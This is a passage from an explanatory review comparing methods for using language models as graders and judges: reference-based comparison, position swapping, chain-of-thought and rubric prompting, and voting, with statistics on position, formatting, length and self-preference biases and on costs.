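The most reliable method was comparative prompting, a single call in which the judge compares the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. The reference shows the judge what a correct solution looks like. Debaters that can't solve the problem lack this information, and their critic may persuade the judge to change a correct grade.

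Other grading studies have found similar results. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked answers to school and textbook questions. Without the official solution, a committee of all five was off by 12.7% of the available marks, almost the same as its members' average error (12.8%). We would expect this if the judges mostly erred in the same direction, because averaging can't cancel such errors. With the official solution, the committee's error fell to 8.3%, while Claude's alone was 6.5%. A false solution made the marks significantly less accurate, so developers need a reference solution they can trust.

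In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap open models a reference proof and a human-written rubric. Each model agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at up to a hundredth of the cost. The test included only 200 solutions, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

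A report by the research organization RAND likewise found that grading with a single rubric was more accurate than several more complex pipelines. Splitting the assessment into separate criteria had helped LLaMA-2 in Branch-Solve-Merge, but in the RAND report it did consistently worse than simpler approaches. This may be because a judge that sees only one criterion loses useful context, as the small Qwen judge seemed to when it graded medical answers one criterion at a time.

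A reference comparison is still not the best choice for every problem. *Mixture of Graders*, a related paper from 2026, tested 13 grading strategies and again found comparative prompting the best on average, but in hindsight another strategy was best for 76% of problems. A high figure is expected with so many strategies. If all 13 were equally good and only luck separated them, any given one would fail to come first on about 92% of problems.

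The better evidence is that a small language model could predict some of these differences in advance. The researchers trained it to choose a strategy using only the problem and its reference solution. This reduced the squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, and it also worked on solutions from a model that was not included in the training data. Like CaLLM, it needs human grades for training.

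## Nine debiasing strategies compared on five judges

The best grading strategy can depend on the judge as well as the problem. Soumik tested nine strategies on the same five judges and the same pairs of answers, so this is the most direct comparison of the remedies described so far. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five models are now old.

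### The strategies and the test pairs

| Strategy | How it works |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A short prompt asks for a verdict with reasoning |
| Rubric | The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the totals decide |
| CoT | The judge must analyze the answers step by step before its verdict |
| Position swap | The judge sees both orders, and disagreement counts as a tie |
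| Same-family vote | One judge runs three times at different temperatures, and the majority wins |
| Cross-family vote | Judges from different companies vote |
| Reference | The judge also sees a reference answer |
| Budget combination | Position swap, with a prompt that includes both the rubric and CoT |
| Full combination | A larger combination of strategies |

The paper includes results for only five of the nine strategies: the baseline, rubric, chain-of-thought, position swap and budget combination. The appendix meant for the full results contains only a heading, but Soumik released the remaining results as data files.

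The baseline prompt already calls for some reasoning, so the CoT results show the effect of asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it may reason at length regardless of the prompt.

The comparison uses three sets of answer pairs. The 400 pairs from MT-Bench come with human verdicts, 97 of which are ties. The 200 pairs from LLMBar always have a winner, but the worse answer often looks better. Soumik built the third set, in which the answers differ only in position, length or formatting, so the right verdict is a tie.

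### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the human one exactly, including ties. GPT-4o's figure for position swap covers only 391 pairs.

| Judge | Baseline | Rubric | CoT | Position swap | Budget combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
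| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 65.5 |

The combination helped three judges, by 4.5 to 11.5 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little under any strategy. CoT alone clearly helped only Claude. These figures look low partly because a judge that never declares a tie can match at most 303 of the 400 human verdicts, or 76%.

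To separate real gains from luck, Soumik used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs that one strategy got right and the other got wrong. If the baseline alone was right on b pairs and the new strategy alone on c pairs, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For Claude with the combination, b was 23 and c was 69, which gives χ² = 45² / 92 = 22.0. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. For Llama, the counts were 27 and 45, which gives a χ² of only 4.0 (p = 0.045). With 20 comparisons, one such result would be unsurprising even if no strategy worked.

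After correction for the 20 comparisons, only Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gains from the combination remain significant. Claude's gain from CoT alone (p = 0.004) narrowly misses significance. Soumik estimates that, with 400 pairs, the study can reliably detect only gains of about 4 to 5 points or more, so the small changes in the table could hide modest effects in either direction.

Soumik later revised the paper, and comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. Claude's gains from CoT and from the combination hardly changed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from position swap fell from 4.6 points to 0.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from the combination rose from 1.2 points to 7.5. The first version recommended position swap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the revised figures no longer support that recommendation.

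### Claude's ties

Claude's large gain from CoT may have less to do with bias than with its habit of declaring ties.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ties | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.5% | 58.0% |
| Rubric | 24.2% | 60.0% |
| CoT | 3.5% | 65.2% |
| Position swap | 32.8% | 58.8% |
| Budget combination | 12.5% | 69.5% |

With the baseline prompt, Claude called about as many ties as people did, but often on different pairs. The other four judges called ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs. Step-by-step analysis made Claude pick a winner much more often, and many of those choices were right.

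A better baseline prompt might have raised Claude's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) as much as CoT did. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models on a larger sample of MT-Bench with their own prompt. For the other four judges, they found kappas of 0.44 to 0.47, close to Soumik's baselines of 0.42 to 0.46. Claude scored 0.440 in their test but only 0.358 with Soumik's baseline, and CoT raised it to 0.445. So Soumik's short prompt seems to have suited Claude unusually badly, and CoT seems to have made up for that.

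Position swap and CoT complement each other. Claude already gave many ties, and swapping alone added more. When the two are combined, the prompt pushes Claude to choose, and the swap then turns any choice that depends on the order into a tie. The remaining ties are therefore more likely to be pairs that really are close. The rubric may also have contributed, since Soumik did not test CoT and position swap together without it.

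### Why swapping hurts when every pair has a winner

On LLMBar, CoT was the best strategy for all five judges, and position swap made all of them worse. The table gives percentage accuracy from the first version of the paper.

| Judge | Baseline | Rubric | CoT | Position swap | Budget combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
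| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.5 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

In the revised version, CoT raises Claude from 74.0% to 87.0%, and swapping lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.5 points, compared with 4.0 in the earlier version. Claude again gains far more from CoT than the other judges. We would expect this if many of its baseline errors were ties, since a tie is always wrong on LLMBar.

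CoT lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs in 2023. Soumik's judges are newer and also gave some reasoning at baseline, so comparing the two results doesn't show why they differ.

The loss from swapping follows from how the strategy treats disagreement. Let c be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer in both orders, and f the share on which its choice flips from one answer to the other. A flipped pair is right in exactly one order, so

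- average accuracy with one call = c + f/2
- accuracy with position swap = c

Swapping the order of the answers lowers a judge's score by f/2, where f is the share of pairs on which its verdict flips. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.5 points, which implies that it flipped on about 15% of pairs, or 30 out of 200. This is an estimate because the baseline used one order per pair instead of averaging over both.

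Some of those flips were probably chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a 2026 paper, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each prompt without changing anything. The average flip rate per pair was 6.2% with the answers in one order and 7.6% in the other. Its pairs came from two similar Gemini models and may have been closer in quality than LLMBar's. Position swap turns a flip into a tie whether chance or bias caused it.

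The size of the penalty also depends on the scoring. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), which uses LLMBar to test judges in several languages, reports both strict accuracy and accuracy with half credit for ties. With half credit, a flipped pair is worth 0.5 on average both before and after the swap, so the penalty disappears. Soumik rejects half credit because pipelines that use LLM judges need a definite verdict.

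That is a reasonable choice if the developer has to pick a winner for every pair, but a different swap procedure would also make sense. The judge could reread its two arguments and decide, as in the original LLMBar experiments, or the developer could average the judge's probabilities over both orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested averaging on a range of judges and concluded that it is "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

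### When a tie can be right

On MT-Bench, position swap helped or made little difference because a tie is sometimes the correct verdict. Suppose people call a share t of the flipped pairs ties. With one call, the judge is wrong on all of those and right on half of the rest. With position swap, it is right on all of those and wrong on the rest. The change in accuracy per flipped pair is

t − (1 − t)/2 = (3t − 1)/2.

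Swapping therefore increases the number of correct verdicts only if people see a tie in more than a third of the flipped pairs. People saw a tie in 24% of all 400 pairs, which would not be enough, but judges tend to flip on close pairs, where people are also more likely to see a tie. With swapping, Llama called 67 ties instead of 14 and gave 12 more correct verdicts. If all 53 extra ties came from flips, people must have called about half of those pairs ties.

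A developer can use the same rule without running the whole experiment, by collecting human labels only for the pairs on which the judge flips. If few of those pairs are real ties, the swap will lower accuracy under strict scoring.

### Position bias on real pairs

Soumik's position-bias scores, at most 0.04, came from an easy test with identical answers. Norman and colleagues used real MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and their results closely match the gains Soumik found from swapping the order of the answers.

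| Judge | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Gain from swapping on MT-Bench (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | about +2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.057 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +4.8 |

The judges with more position bias gained more from the remedy for it. This pattern could be partly luck, because it covers only five judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have fitted it in the first version of Soumik's paper. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that a judge can pass a test with identical answers and have a severe position bias on ordinary ones.

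### Style bias

Formatting had a much larger effect. For 50 questions, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content once in markdown and once as plain prose. The first version of the paper always showed the markdown answer first and found a bias between 0.76 and 0.92 for every judge. The revision also showed each pair in reverse order. In the table, +1 means the markdown answer always won, and a negative score means prose won more often.

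| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

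GPT-4o's score fell from at least 0.76 to 0.10. If the order alone explained this, GPT-4o would have had to favor prose strongly whenever prose came first, with a score of −0.56 or lower. That would be a large position bias of the kind that tests with identical answers fail to reveal. Alternatively, the two runs may have differed in some other way. Soumik did not fix the version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have updated the model between runs.

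A preference for markdown may also be legitimate, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read. To check this, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the two versions of 30 answers. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer all 30 times. The remaining two picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed on 53% of pairs, both close to chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

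These percentages alone understate Llama's bias, because Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and picked prose in 3%, while the two human raters never called a tie. On the signed scale, Llama scores +0.70 on these pairs and the human raters about +0.13. The human figure is rough because it comes from two raters and 30 pairs, but for four of the five judges, the gap from the human raters is too wide for that to matter much.

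CoT reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. In the first version, the budget combination lowered the average over four judges from 0.84 to 0.58. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This works whatever the judge's preferences are, but it removes any formatting that helps the reader.

Formatting may do less harm when one answer is clearly wrong. Yin and colleagues added equations and step headings to wrong solutions to math problems and left the correct solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B did so 91.2% of the time. The style bias in Soumik's pairs thus mostly affects choices between answers of about equal quality, which is important for a leaderboard with many such answers.

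### Longer answers and the judge's own family

No strategy reduced verbosity bias in all five judges. Soumik measured this bias on 50 pairs, each containing a short answer and an expanded one. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Baseline | CoT | Budget combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
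| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Average | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.33 |

CoT shifted four judges' preferences toward the longer answer and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of the shifts are small for a test with 50 pairs, but GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly preferring the longer answer. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt makes the longer answer seem more thorough.

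The judges could still recognize an incomplete answer. When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases under every strategy.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite bias, with all five judges preferring the shorter answer. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original, and the revised scores treat whichever answer is actually longer as the verbose one. That correction alone seems too small to reverse the result, so the verbosity figures deserve less trust than the style figures.

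Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in the same five judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.004 for each judge. These correlations are surprisingly low, because longer answers are often better and even a fair judge should choose them somewhat more often. Pooling both orders could have cancelled the effect if the calculation did not also swap the lengths.

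Soumik's results on self-preference are harder to interpret because the test does not control for quality. In the first version, each judge compared 50 answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the Gemini answers by 0.56, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o favored Claude's, by 0.22 and 0.48 respectively. The revision adds 100 pairs that include answers by GPT-4o and Llama.

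### What a verdict costs

| Judge with the budget combination | Agreement on MT-Bench | Approximate cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | $0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | $0.015 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.5% | Free through Google's cloud service at the time |

For 100,000 verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $100 and Claude about $1,500. Norman and colleagues list Llama, which is not always free, at $0.90 per million input tokens, three times the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

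Soumik describes CoT as costing no more than the baseline because both need one call. But providers also charge for the text a judge writes, so longer reasoning costs more. With the budget combination, users are charged for that reasoning twice, once in each order.

Switching judges can save more money than switching debiasing strategies. Claude with the combined strategy cost about fifteen times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and agreed with people slightly less often.

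### Evidence from newer judges

No later study has repeated all nine strategies on newer models, but several test parts of the comparison. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges include ten from their newest tier, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With a single call per pair, the best of them reached a kappa of 0.511 on MT-Bench, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.549 with Soumik's combination. An old, cheap judge with a good procedure may therefore match a new one called once per pair, although the samples differ and position swap has an advantage on a benchmark with many ties.

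This would not hold on harder questions. On JudgeBench, where verdicts depend on whether an answer is correct, kappa was 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.578 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The median flip rate across 16 judges also rose, from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3-70B's rose from 8% to 25%. Since every JudgeBench pair has a correct answer, Llama would lose about 13 points under position swap with strict scoring.

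Some newer judges still favor an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. They switched off built-in reasoning for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those two models' figures may not apply when it is on.

Detailed prompts can help newer judges on subjective tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models rate how toxic a sentence was on several scales and compared their ratings with human annotators'. A long prompt with scoring rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure reduced the average deviation from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The prompt made almost no difference to sentiment ratings, which were already close to the human ones. Much of the improvement on toxicity came from a scale from −3 to 3, which judges misread without detailed instructions.

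The same study has a result that can substitute for the one on cross-family votes, which Soumik did not report. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. The absolute gain is small because a typical toxicity judge was off by only 0.16 points before averaging.

*BayesJudge* argues that pooling also cancels position biases. But Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second slot, and the paper's other two judges would not offset this, because GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

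*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that taking the majority of repeated votes by one judge improves verdicts, though each additional vote helps less. Its judges check whether AI agents' work meets a list of requirements, and other votes can easily correct a random mistake on one requirement.
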